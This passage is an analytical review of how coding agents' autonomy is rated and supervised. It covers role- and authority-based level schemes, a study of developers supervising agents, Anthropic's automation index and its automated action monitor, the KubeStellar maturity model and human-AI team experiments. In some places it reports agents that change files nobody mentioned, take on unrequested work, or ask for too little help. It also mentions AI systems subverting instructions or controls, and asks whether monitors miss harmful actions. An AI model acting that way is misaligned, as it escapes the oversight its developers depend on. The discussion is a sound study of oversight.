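If the pass mark on a set of caching tasks is 90%, an agent that scores 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 92% with an engineer's advice is rated L3. This rating measures how much help the agent needs, which may differ from how much it asks for. In real use, it might never consult anyone and get 40% of the work wrong. Asking for too little help is more dangerous than asking for too much, because the certificate is supposed to guarantee that the agent won't act above L3.

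The measured level also depends on the agent's capability. If the developer installs a better model that scores 95% alone, the agent moves to L5 even though nobody has redesigned how it interacts with its user. The developer could include a more direct test in the autonomy case, which would present the agent with consequential choices and count how often it stops to ask.

Software teams would also struggle to keep a certificate valid because their models and codebases change often. Feng and colleagues allow faster renewal after minor updates, but someone would have to establish that an update is minor.

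### Levels built from four kinds of authority

*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) defines levels, from AL0 to AL4, by what an agent has the authority to do. The metamodel, a template for describing working methods, describes people and AI agents in the same terms. (Hasan is not the Hassan of the driving-style levels.)

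| Level | Carry out a task | Split it into sub-tasks | Start new tasks | Reorganise the collaboration | Person's part in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0. Passive tool | No | No | No | No | Always decides |
| AL1. Suggestive assistant | Suggestions only | No | No | No | Confirms any use of the output |
| AL2. Delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No | Depends on the context |
| AL3. Proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its assigned work | No | Approves critical decisions |
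| AL4. Autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Oversees |

An agent's level in this scheme can change with the task, the context and the "collaboration pattern", meaning how the team coordinates and makes decisions. Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with a tool in which AI agents play a product owner, a developer and a tester. When the group drafts requirements, the developer and tester agents only make suggestions to the product owner, so they are at AL1. When the group ranks the requirements, each agent produces its own rankings, and the developer and tester agents rise to AL2.

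The example is consistent with Feng and colleagues' view that a level depends on more than the technology. But the rise to AL2 is debatable. A manager agent combines the rankings and settles conflicts according to the user's vote, so one could just as well call each ranking a suggestion. Hasan and colleagues describe their work as a vision and haven't tested the levels on teams. They also leave for future work which features of a task or context should raise or lower a level, which is what a team would most need to know.

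Four yes-or-no authorities allow sixteen combinations. AL0 and AL1 both grant no authority, so the five levels cover only four of these combinations. For example, an agent that can open a new task whenever errors rise but must follow a fixed script to handle it doesn't fit any level.

The two schemes can rank different uses of the same agent in opposite orders. The table below applies their definitions to three ways a team might use an invented agent on the slow web service.

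| What the team lets the agent do | Feng and colleagues | Metamodel |
|---|---|---|
| Every night, adjust how long the cache keeps each price, within fixed limits, and release the change. The engineer can only shut the agent off. | L5, observer | AL2, delegated executor |
| Add a cache on request, planning the steps itself. The engineer approves the merge. | L4, approver | AL3, proactive actor |
| Run the whole project to speed up the service, starting new tasks and reassigning other agents. It consults the engineer about the plan and each major trade-off. | L3, consultant | AL4, autonomous orchestrator |

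Feng and colleagues' levels rise as the person does less, while the metamodel's rise as the agent gains authority. In the nightly job, the agent makes one narrow decision with nobody else taking part, whereas in the whole project it has wide powers but the engineer is involved throughout. A manager who kept agents below level 4 would therefore allow only the nightly job under the metamodel, and only the project under Feng and colleagues' levels.

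Hasan and colleagues try to connect authority to human involvement. They match AL2 to levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's automation scale, where a person approves an action or has time to stop it. They offer the match only as a rough guide, and it fits narrow, unattended jobs poorly. The nightly job, for example, is at level 7 or above, because the engineer finds out what it did afterwards, if at all.

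### What supervisors do during a task

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents. Each developer brought a task from their own project and worked on it for about 40 minutes with their usual tools, thinking aloud. They then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers started from Sheridan's earlier account of supervising machines (plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn) and revised it as they compared the diagrams with what they had observed. They ended up with seven stages, which would look like this for the cache:

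1. Plan: the engineer writes down the goal, the limits and what would count as success, often revising the plan with an AI. The plan also serves as the agent's instructions.
2. Monitor: she follows the agent's reasoning and file changes as it works.
3. Wait: she leaves it running and does something else.
4. Review: she runs the tests, reads the changes and tries the product page. One price is out of date.
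5. Teach: she tells the agent what it got wrong, and it starts work again.
6. Manual fix: she corrects a setting herself because that is quicker than explaining it.
7. Update assets: she adds a rule to the project's instruction file so that future agents clear the cache after every price change.

She may repeat review and correction several times, and the last stage is optional. If monitoring reveals a fundamental problem, she stops the agent and returns to planning.

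A developer may occupy several of Feng and colleagues' roles during one task. She is a collaborator while she and the agent revise the plan, and something like an operator when she fixes the code. She may not even be an observer while she waits for the agent, as one participant sometimes watched YouTube during that time. Assigning a single level to the whole task would hide these changes, including the point when she has to return and work out what the agent has done.

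Park and colleagues then looked for the same stages in online discussions. From 41,757 Reddit posts between May and August 2026, they selected 102 threads with 12,912 comments. In the first 30 threads they coded, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Of these, 366 concerned review, 204 planning and 73 monitoring. The counts reflect what developers discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time. But they fit the interviews, in which developers treated review as a separate job from watching the agent work.

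Three demands on developers recurred across the stages. They had to keep the agent to their intent, because it might change the criteria or add work nobody asked for. They had to enforce quality, because working code could still be repetitive or hard to maintain. They also had to keep understanding a codebase they were no longer writing, or risk the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. One developer periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent "just to keep the map in my head".

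Developers responded by planning more thoroughly, turning repeated corrections into reusable rules and checks, and having other agents do some of the supervising. One ran separate AI reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. Others had one agent review the code and send its criticisms to the agent that wrote it, repeating this until the reviewer found no more problems. The developer then supervises a group of agents and has to decide in advance what they should look for and when they should stop.

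Some developers on Reddit said that a thorough plan let their agents run for days and return clean code. But one developer whom Park and colleagues observed said that a plan can't capture everything they intend, and that the gaps appear only in review. The study didn't measure how much correction different plans needed, so it can't show how far planning can replace review. Park and colleagues suggest studying this in future research.

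The seven stages rest on a small sample. Park and colleagues acknowledge that 40 minutes is a short window and that showing participants Sheridan's stages may have influenced their diagrams. The Reddit sample also favours enthusiasts, since 96 of the 102 threads came from forums about Claude Code or Codex, and the researchers chose threads with the most passages about supervision. The study is good evidence that supervising agents involves all these kinds of work, but it doesn't measure how well developers do that work or how often they miss a serious mistake.

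### A scale used for measurement

The AI company Anthropic uses a set of levels to measure how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude performs. It introduced this R&D Automation Index in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The levels come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks involved in building AI, such as monitoring a training run, and rates each from 0 to 5:

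| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1. Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | Works much as before |
| 2. Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3. Collaborates | Large parts of the task, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
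| 4. Leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5. Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic uses "AL" for "automation level", while the metamodel uses it for autonomy level, so it is safer to identify levels by name than by number. In the metamodel, AL4 includes the authority to reorganise the collaboration. Anthropic's AL4, "leads", requires only that the AI do most of a task under supervision, which could be AL3 in the metamodel.

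Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work in August was at "collaborates" or above, and none was autonomous. So nearly two-thirds was at "collaborates", where a person directs the AI closely.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic produced these figures by examining records of its internal work, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. A model might overestimate Claude's part in a project because Claude wrote the most detailed account of it. Human raters would also have trouble, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings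 quite subjective.

Even if every rating is right, a move from "collaborates" to "leads" could have two causes. Claude may have become able to finish tasks that used to need close direction, or Anthropic's staff may have started directing it less closely. Feng and colleagues would count the second as a design decision. The 26% is therefore uncertain evidence that agents can be trusted with more freedom, because part of the rise may only reflect freedom that staff had already given Claude.

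*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes other metrics that would help, including how researchers divide their time and incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions or controls. If the time staff spend checking fell much faster than the number of mistakes they had to correct, that would suggest they had stepped back, whether or not Claude had improved.

Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor its metrics, but a related assessment suggests that the results may be hard for the public to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

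Anthropic published figures on oversight alongside the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran. That month it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 50 of these a week went to people.

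A person who supervises Claude on a task may still examine its work closely. But across the company, people see only the cases that automated systems select. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything harmful or that the monitor often misses it. Somebody would have to check a sample of the actions that the monitor allowed to find out which.

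## Levels defined by tests and feedback: the KubeStellar project

Levels based on a person's role describe what that person does at each stage, but not when they can safely do less. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) bases its levels on what a project has to write down, test and measure before its agents can do more. The model was published in April 2026 and extended from five levels to six by the end of that month. Anderson considers a team that gives agents full autonomy without measuring their work reckless rather than mature.

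Andy Anderson of IBM Research is the chief maintainer of KubeStellar, an open-source project for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. He took the idea of sequential levels, and the rule against skipping any, from the Capability Maturity Model. His levels describe the codebase rather than the people, so a developer working alone can reach the top level.

| Level | Feedback | Person's role | What prompts the next level |
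|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | None that outlasts a session | Executor: starts every exchange and reviews all output | She keeps making the same corrections |
| 2. Instructed | One-way: files give the agents her preferences | Rule-writer | She can't tell how well the agents are performing |
| 3. Measured | Two-way: tests and acceptance rates, which she interprets | Analyst | She keeps making adjustments that follow directly from the data |
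| 4. Adaptive | Closed loop: measurements trigger automatic responses | Governor | The project's files now determine most of what the system does |
| 5. Self-sustaining | Several loops, some of which revise the system's own guidance | Strategist | Agents on fixed schedules fall behind when work surges |
| 6. Fully autonomous | A program matches the activity of several agents to demand | Sets the direction | (top level) |

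At level 1, for example, the engineer with the slow web service tells the assistant every morning not to cache account balances. At level 2, she puts that rule in a file that every agent reads. At level 3, she records how many of the agents' caching changes she merges, and at level 4, the system proposes fewer changes of the kinds she rejects. At level 5, the system also rewrites the rules based on what she merged. Level 6 adds more agents that divide the work. Anderson considers this a different kind of step because the new problems are scheduling and coordination.

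### Sixteen weeks of KubeStellar Console

Anderson bases the model on KubeStellar Console, a dashboard for managing several Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run software together). He started the project alone in mid-December 2025, using Claude Code to write the code and GitHub Copilot to review it. For two weeks, features that would normally take days took hours. Then the agents began changing files he hadn't mentioned and repeating the same design mistakes, and each fix broke three other things. Soon he was spending more time reviewing and reverting code than he would have spent writing it.

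In weeks 3 and 4 he wrote instruction files, which began as a list of things for the agents to stop doing. A guide to building the dashboard's components covered about 90% of his reasons for rejecting the agents' changes. The agents stopped repeating the same mistakes, but he still had only a general impression of how well they were doing.

He spent weeks 5 to 8 mostly on tests, which he calls the most important investment of the project. He added 32 test suites that run every night and check things like accessibility, speed and changes in appearance. Test coverage reached 91%, meaning the tests run 91% of the code, though they may not check everything it does. He also began recording how many of the agents' pull requests in each category the project merged and how many it closed.

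In weeks 9 to 12 the system started acting on those records. A program called Auto-QA searched the code for problems four times a day, filed them as issues and adjusted its priorities based on which kinds of changes the project merged. Another program looked for new issues every 15 minutes. By weeks 13 to 16, an issue filed at two in the morning could have a tested fix ready for Anderson to review at six. Once a week the system analysed its merged pull requests and updated its own guidance, adding advice such as keeping changes under 50 lines.

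One of Anderson's examples of success is more troubling than he suggests. In April a user complained that the dashboard called a cluster healthy although some of its programs couldn't start. Within ten minutes, before anyone had read the complaint, the system replied that the label refers to the machines and that the programs have a separate status. It could explain this because the tests and documentation recorded the design decision. But the label had misled a user, so it may be a bad label. Agents that treat the existing tests as the definition of correct behaviour will defend a design even when a complaint shows that it should change.

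### The operator category

Auto-QA gives each category of change a weight, which determines how much work it creates in that category. The project merged 62% of the agents' accessibility changes, so accessibility got a weight of 0.93. In the "operator" category, the project merged only 11 of 140 pull requests, or about 8%, and closed the rest. The system blocks any category with a merge rate below 20%, so it set the operator weight to zero and stopped attempting such changes.

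The decision was statistically safe. A category with a true merge rate of 20% would average 28 merges in 140 attempts, and the chance of getting 11 or fewer is well under one in a thousand. The system could have stopped sooner. At the observed rate of 8%, about 3 of the first 40 attempts would have been merged, compared with an average of 8 for a category at the 20% threshold.

This is a good use of a record, because it took work away from agents that were doing it badly. But once the weight is zero, the category produces no new pull requests and its rate can't recover. Even with a better model, the system will keep avoiding operator changes until someone lets a few through as a trial. The rate also doesn't explain the failures. The agents may have written bad code, or Auto-QA may have requested changes nobody wanted, in which case better code wouldn't have helped.

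### A test that passed 85% of the time

Automatic decisions can only be as reliable as the tests they depend on. One of KubeStellar's tests, which covered drag and drop, passed only 85% of the time because of a timing problem with an animation. A person can rerun a test like this when it fails and move on, but in KubeStellar, test results determined whether a change could merge. Anderson found that the test was blocking good fixes at random and letting bad ones through, and he spent three days repairing it.

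Suppose, for example, that 5 of every 100 changes break drag and drop, and that the test fails all 5 along with about 14 of the 95 good changes. Roughly three-quarters of its failures are then false alarms. An agent that tries to repair the code after every failure will spend most of its effort on code that already works. If the agent instead reruns the test until it passes, the good changes get through, but so does any bad change that fails only some of the time.

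Adding more tests makes this problem worse. If a good change had to pass nine independent checks, each as unreliable as this one, it would pass all nine only 23% of the time. A project that adds tests to earn more autonomy therefore also has to make each test more reliable.

### More merges, fewer recorded approvals

Anderson reports that the project merged 16 pull requests a day in the first period, then 29, then 40 in March and 81 in April. He attributes the April rise to Hive, the level 6 system, which assigns work to several agents and speeds them up or slows them down as issues accumulate. But he reports only "20+" autonomous merges in Hive's first week. The rise from 40 to 81 a day adds nearly 290 merges a week, and 20 is about 7% of that. Something else must account for most of the increase, perhaps a better model, more sessions running at once or smaller changes.

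More merges don't necessarily mean better software, because following the advice to keep changes under 50 lines will split the same work into more pull requests. The number of closed issues is no better a measure, because Auto-QA opened 523 of the 2,115 issues filed by 8 April. Some of the others were presumably about bugs that the agents had introduced, and a project with worse code would have more of those to close. The share of merged changes that somebody later had to reverse or repair would be more informative.

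The overall acceptance rate of 86.3% also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on the share of pull requests that came from Copilot, whose rate was only 37.3%. In Anderson's slightly earlier figures, up to 8 April, the project had merged 2,765 of 3,397 pull requests (81.4%), including 319 of Copilot's 812 (39.3%). Assuming none of Copilot's were still open, that leaves 2,446 of 2,585 from everyone else, or about 95%. At these rates, the overall figure would rise from 81.4% to 86.3% if Copilot's share of the pull requests fell from 24% to about 15%, even if no agent improved.

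The gap between Copilot and the rest is also a problem for Anderson's central claim that the intelligence of such a system lies in its instructions, tests and feedback, and that the model is replaceable. Copilot worked on the same codebase, but the project rejected most of its submissions. It may have had harder tasks, or less help from Anderson, who worked with Claude directly. If so, the tasks and the help matter a great deal, and good tests alone don't ensure that an agent's work is accepted.

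An acceptance rate reflects quality only if somebody examines the changes. OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that rates the security practices of open-source projects, scanned KubeStellar Console on 13 April. The results, republished by Ecosyste.ms, show that automated tests had checked all 28 merged pull requests in the sample, but that none of 30 changes had a recorded approval. This doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the changes, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without formally approving it. However, KubeStellar (2026) had announced in March that a human maintainer approved all of the more than 90 pull requests merged in the previous two weeks. That total is also hard to reconcile with 40 merges a day, which would come to 560 over two weeks.

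There was also no comparison project that used the same agents with fewer tests. The records begin on 16 January, when the repository was created. Anderson's timeline places levels 1 and 2 in the four weeks before that, so his account of them rests on memory. He acknowledges that he is describing one project with one maintainer, that a dashboard is not safety-critical, and that he can't observe projects that stalled before reaching the higher levels.

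### Autonomy earned by record

In an article for CNCF, the foundation that hosts KubeStellar, Anderson advises "measurement first, automation second." GitLab, which sells a platform for storing and reviewing code, offers a similar rule in its playbook for working with agents. In the playbook, an agent moves from making suggestions, to taking actions that a person approves, to supervised autonomy. Before each move, the team should set a threshold, such as a success rate over enough instances, and check that the agent has reached it. Once it has, reviewers should regularly ask why the agent doesn't have more freedom yet.

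GitLab applies this to single steps of a workflow, not to the whole codebase. Its main example is a company whose first AI code reviewer made so many mistakes that engineers stopped trusting it. The company tried other review tools with a few teams, found that they caught problems people had missed, and expanded their use. Later it let an agent try to fix the problems these tools flagged, with a person checking the result. The example shows a cautious rollout but doesn't test the rule, because GitLab gives no threshold or error rate for any of these steps.

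Hive's first week can help illustrate how many instances are enough. Suppose Hive made exactly 20 autonomous merges that week, none caused an incident, and each merge independently has the same chance p of causing one. The chance of 20 clean merges in a row is then (1 − p)^20.

If an agent's failure rate p were 10%, it would still have a 12% chance of completing 20 merges without an incident, so a clean record of that length is quite compatible with a poor agent. A common convention is to reject any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives a limit of about 14%, so the record shows only that the failure rate is probably below that. At 81 merges a day, a 14% failure rate would mean about 11 incidents daily.

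Anderson also says that Hive closed more than 36 issues without a production incident. Counting 36 issues instead of 20 merges lowers the limit to 8%. The same equation gives the number of clean merges needed for stricter limits:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean merges needed | Time at 20 merges a week |
|---|---|---|
| Above 14% | 20 | 1 week |
| Above 5% | 59 | 3 weeks |
| Above 1% | 299 | 15 weeks |
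| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | Nearly 3 years |

A single incident considerably increases the number of merges the team needs to support the 1% limit, to 473 in total. Even a 1% rate may be too high, since at April's pace it would allow an incident most days. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm an incident can do.

The calculation also assumes that the team notices every failure. Some faults, such as a pricing error that occurs only at the end of the quarter, take longer than a week to appear. Anderson agrees that one week is too short to show how Hive behaves over time.

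Acceptance rates have a worse version of this problem, because a reviewer who approves everything gives the agent a perfect score. GitLab warns that such a checkpoint is worse than none because it creates confidence without scrutiny, but GitLab also recommends acceptance as one measure for granting more autonomy. A team following the playbook would need to confirm that its reviewers still reject bad changes before relying on the acceptance rate.

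### A new model starts a new record

The 299 merges have to come from an agent whose failure rate stays the same, but software teams rarely go 15 weeks without changing their agents. KubeStellar's *Development Methodology*, from June 2026, recommends two versions of Claude Opus and supports agents from three other companies. Hive can also run on different models. In the CNCF article, Anderson estimates that replacing a model takes a weekend, while rebuilding the tests and feedback around it would take three months.

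He may be right about the installation, but a weekend isn't long enough to build a new record. The old tests will catch the same mistakes as before, but incidents come from the mistakes that tests miss, and a new model may make different ones, even if it makes fewer. The team can still learn something from the earlier record about the tests, the kind of work and how easy it is to undo a bad release, but it can't count the previous model's 299 merges as the new one's. A reasonable compromise would be to restore human approval for a while after the change and see how many of the new model's mistakes get past the tests.

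Smaller changes can also make an agent's record a less reliable guide to its current behavior. Each Hive agent rereads its policy file whenever it starts work, so edits take effect at once. This makes agents easy to correct, but an agent that made clean merges last week may be working under different rules today.

### Whether a project can skip levels

Part of Anderson's "you cannot skip levels" is true by definition. A system can't adjust itself to acceptance rates that nobody has recorded, so level 4 needs the records from level 3. It is less clear that level 2 must come before level 3. Anderson argues in the CNCF article that instructions removed enough noise to make measurement possible. But many older projects had thorough tests before anyone wrote an instruction file for an AI agent, and they could start counting accepted changes immediately. They would reach level 3 without level 2,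 and could add level 2 in an afternoon, since Anderson estimates that a first instruction file takes 30 minutes.

The case study can't show how a different order would have worked, because it covers a single project that built things in one order. Anderson's list of 33 feedback mechanisms doesn't help either, because he assigns each mechanism to the level at which he introduced it, so none could appear out of order.

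A second project, Bluefin, offers some evidence against the idea that projects reach the levels in a fixed order. Bluefin is a desktop operating system based on Linux, and its maintainers rebuilt their development process around Hive in four or five days in late May 2026, with Anderson's advice. *Agentic Bluefin*, a guide for the project's contributors, matches its current practices to several levels. The project has instruction files from level 2, test suites from level 3 and automatic updates from level 4. The guide describes the top levels as where the project is heading, although Hive already manages its repositories. So a project can adopt the level 6 software before it reaches level 5, and can assemble the lower levels within days of each other. This is still compatible with the weaker claim that agents need tests and instructions, because Bluefin has both.

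Bluefin also adopted Anderson's lesson about unreliable tests. It quarantines any test that gives inconsistent results, and reviewers are supposed to object if someone releases one without a measured pass rate.

Project Bluefin requires agents to stop for a person before changing the system's design, touching security, breaking something that another repository relies on, or merging. Its *Reviewer Guide* requires two approvals on the main repositories and warns that agents sometimes do more than the issue called for. Some changes are exempt, such as routine updates to third-party software, which merge automatically. The guides conflict on the last step before a stable release, which needs approval from two people according to the reviewer guide, while the contributor guide describes a daily promotion that needs no approvals once the tests have passed.

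The target for Hive at Bluefin is to merge a fix less than 30 minutes after a user's report. If two people have to approve most fixes, they would have to be available at any hour and read quickly to meet it. A project that regularly met the target would have reason to check whether its reviewers were still reading the changes they approved.

KubeStellar's own practice is also hard to match with level 6. According to its development documentation, agents handle simple and medium issues, people handle complex ones, and every pull request needs a review. Agents can't merge their own work, and if a change fails its checks twice, a person takes over. Files that control logins or the automated checks get closer scrutiny than documentation. These rules don't strictly contradict Anderson's account of Hive, since one agent could still merge another's changes. But they treat work differently depending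 on its difficulty and the files involved, and a single level for the whole codebase would hide that.

The accounts published since April do little to test the model further. The CNCF article in May repeats the figures from the first 82 days, and Anderson writes in it that others will have to find out whether the approach works beyond a single-maintainer project. Bluefin could test this, since it has several maintainers and a product that people install on their own computers. So far, the performance figures in its contributor guide come from KubeStellar.

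## Whether people and AI working as peers outperform either alone

KubeStellar and Bluefin both keep people involved in the harder changes, which improves the software only if a person adds something the agent lacks. Peer collaboration, the middle phase of the maturity models, rests on the stronger assumption that a person and an AI sharing the work do better than either would alone.

Researchers call it human augmentation when a person and an AI together outperform the person alone, and human-AI synergy when they outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is the weaker result because the gain may come entirely from the AI. Suppose an engineer can fix 60 of 100 slow queries alone, an agent can fix 85 alone, and together they fix 75. That is 15 more than she would fix alone, but the agent would have fixed ten more without her. Augmentation still matters where the law,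 ethics or safety requires a person to take part, as Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone point out in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Otherwise, a team that achieves only augmentation would get better results by letting the agent work alone.

### CentaurEval

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed to measure what a person adds to a coding agent. It has 45 task templates covering software development, machine learning and data science, at three levels of difficulty. Each template takes a fairly standard algorithm and adds complications common in real work, such as vague requirements, diagrams, undocumented old code or business rules. One easy task is to count the numbers up to some limit that read the same in both directions when written in binary. Its description is deliberately long-winded, to make it hard for an AI to work out what the task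 is.

The 45 participants were students and recent graduates who regularly used AI to write code. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4, with up to an hour per task. Copilot also attempted 450 tasks from the same templates by itself. In a fourth condition, a researcher could fix technical faults, such as a missing library, but couldn't help Copilot with the reasoning. Solutions had to pass hidden tests of correctness and efficiency.

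| Tasks passed | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.7% |
| AI with technical faults fixed | 4.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Person alone | 36.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 18.9% |
| Person with AI | 43.3% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 31.1% |

The other four models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did even worse alone. People passed 17 of 90 attempts without AI help and 28 of 90 with it. The overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the results for each difficulty level are less certain. On hard tasks, for example, passes rose from 2 in 30 to 7 in 30.

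Luo and colleagues designed the benchmark so that AI alone would do badly. They kept a template only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most one in 20 versions of it, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most one in ten. They also added repetitive work and unfamiliar algorithms to slow down anyone working without AI, which puts people working alone at a disadvantage too. The results show that people and agents can complement each other on tasks chosen for that purpose, but not how common such tasks are in an ordinary backlog. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites the benchmark as finding that people and AI together outperform either alone on complex tasks, without mentioning how the tasks were selected. The tasks were selected using models available in July 2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may solve some of them without help.

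The participants' logs are more useful than the scores for understanding how peers work together. In one successful attempt, the participant realised that the old code in the project was a distraction, which the agent had missed when working alone. He changed the strategy, and the agent then suggested an improvement and wrote about 200 lines of code. The AI's ideas also seem to have mattered, as 12 of the 15 best performers said they had used it to suggest a fundamentally different approach, compared with 11 of the other 30.

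Collaboration failed when participants accepted the agent's misreading of the task or let it pursue a bad approach for over 40 minutes before looking at the result, and so contributed nothing the agent lacked.

### Averages across many experiments

Mixed teams look worse in experiments that didn't filter out the AI's successes. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 comparisons. They express each difference as Hedges' g, which measures it in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be combined. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

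| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

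On average, the teams achieved augmentation but not synergy. When the AI alone outperformed the person alone, the team's gain over the person was larger than average, at 0.74. A manager who compares assisted engineers only with unassisted ones could therefore see the largest improvement where the engineers are making the AI's results worse.

In a decision task, the participant picks from a fixed set of options, while a creation task has an open-ended answer. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Programming involves both, since writing a cache with an agent is creation and merging or closing a pull request is a decision. A team that moves from peer collaboration to supervised autonomy shifts its engineers from creation tasks toward decision tasks, where mixed teams would do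 worse if the pattern holds for software.

This finding may not hold for coding agents, because few of the experiments resemble work with one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that they predate today's leading language models and mostly involve systems that classify things. But newer experiments show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 meta-analysis, reports an average gain of 0.53 over the person alone and an average loss of 0.35 against whichever of the two does better alone. The first figure comes from 1,955 comparisons and the second from only 171, because fewer than a tenth of them included an AI working alone. Results vary widely around both averages, so the average loss doesn't rule out people and AI together outperforming either alone on a particular task.

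### Overriding a stronger AI

In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave input and the person made the final decision. A team like this can do worse than the AI alone only if the person overrides it at the wrong times.

Suppose an AI reviewer judges whether each of 100 caching changes is safe to merge. It judges 90 correctly, while the engineer alone would judge 75 correctly. She sees each verdict and can reverse it. Because there are only two possible answers, each reversal either corrects an error or introduces one.

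| How she overrides | Wrong verdicts she corrects (of 10) | Right verdicts she spoils (of 90) | Team's correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Too readily | 4 | 12 | 82 |
| Break-even | 6 | 6 | 90 |
| Selectively | 7 | 2 | 95 |

When she overrides the AI too readily, the team scores 82, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the AI would. She is about three times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one (40% against 13%). But the AI gives nine times as many right verdicts as wrong ones, so she still reverses more right verdicts than wrong ones.

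Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the share of its errors that a human reviewer reverses, and f the share of its correct verdicts that she reverses. The team's accuracy is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h, which is higher than a only if h/f is greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 60% of the time, she must be more than 1.5 times as likely to reverse an error as a correct verdict. The ratio must exceed 9 if the AI is right 90% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time. So as the AI improves, she has to get better at telling its errors from its correct verdicts for the team to outperform the AI alone. Outperforming the AI is harder still when the task is writing code, because the code she substitutes for the agent's may also be wrong.

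To reach 95, she has to reverse seven of the ten wrong verdicts and only two of the right ones. She might manage this by overriding only when she knows something the AI doesn't, for example that a partner company can change prices through a system outside the codebase. A vague feeling that the change looks odd would rarely be enough.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants used the same interface on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, participants scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. This was below the AI's own 73%, so their overrides did more harm than good. When they classified birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, supervisors will be worst at choosing when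 to override an agent on tasks where it outperforms them, and those are the tasks a team is most likely to hand over.

People might get better at this with practice, but few experiments gave them the chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The average effect was −0.31 when the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback. With both explanations and feedback it was +0.30, although this estimate comes from 24 comparisons and the true effect could still be zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

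Code reviewers get more feedback on the bad changes they merge than on the good ones they reject. Customers may complain about a bad change, but nobody runs a rejected one, so the reviewer may never find out that the agent was right.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

Developers can also misjudge whether AI is saving them time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), researchers at METR studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had predicted that it would cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%.

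The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and is weak evidence about current agents. The developers' mistake matters more for maturity models, because a team that assesses itself may wrongly conclude that peer collaboration is working and move to the next level.

METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Over more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

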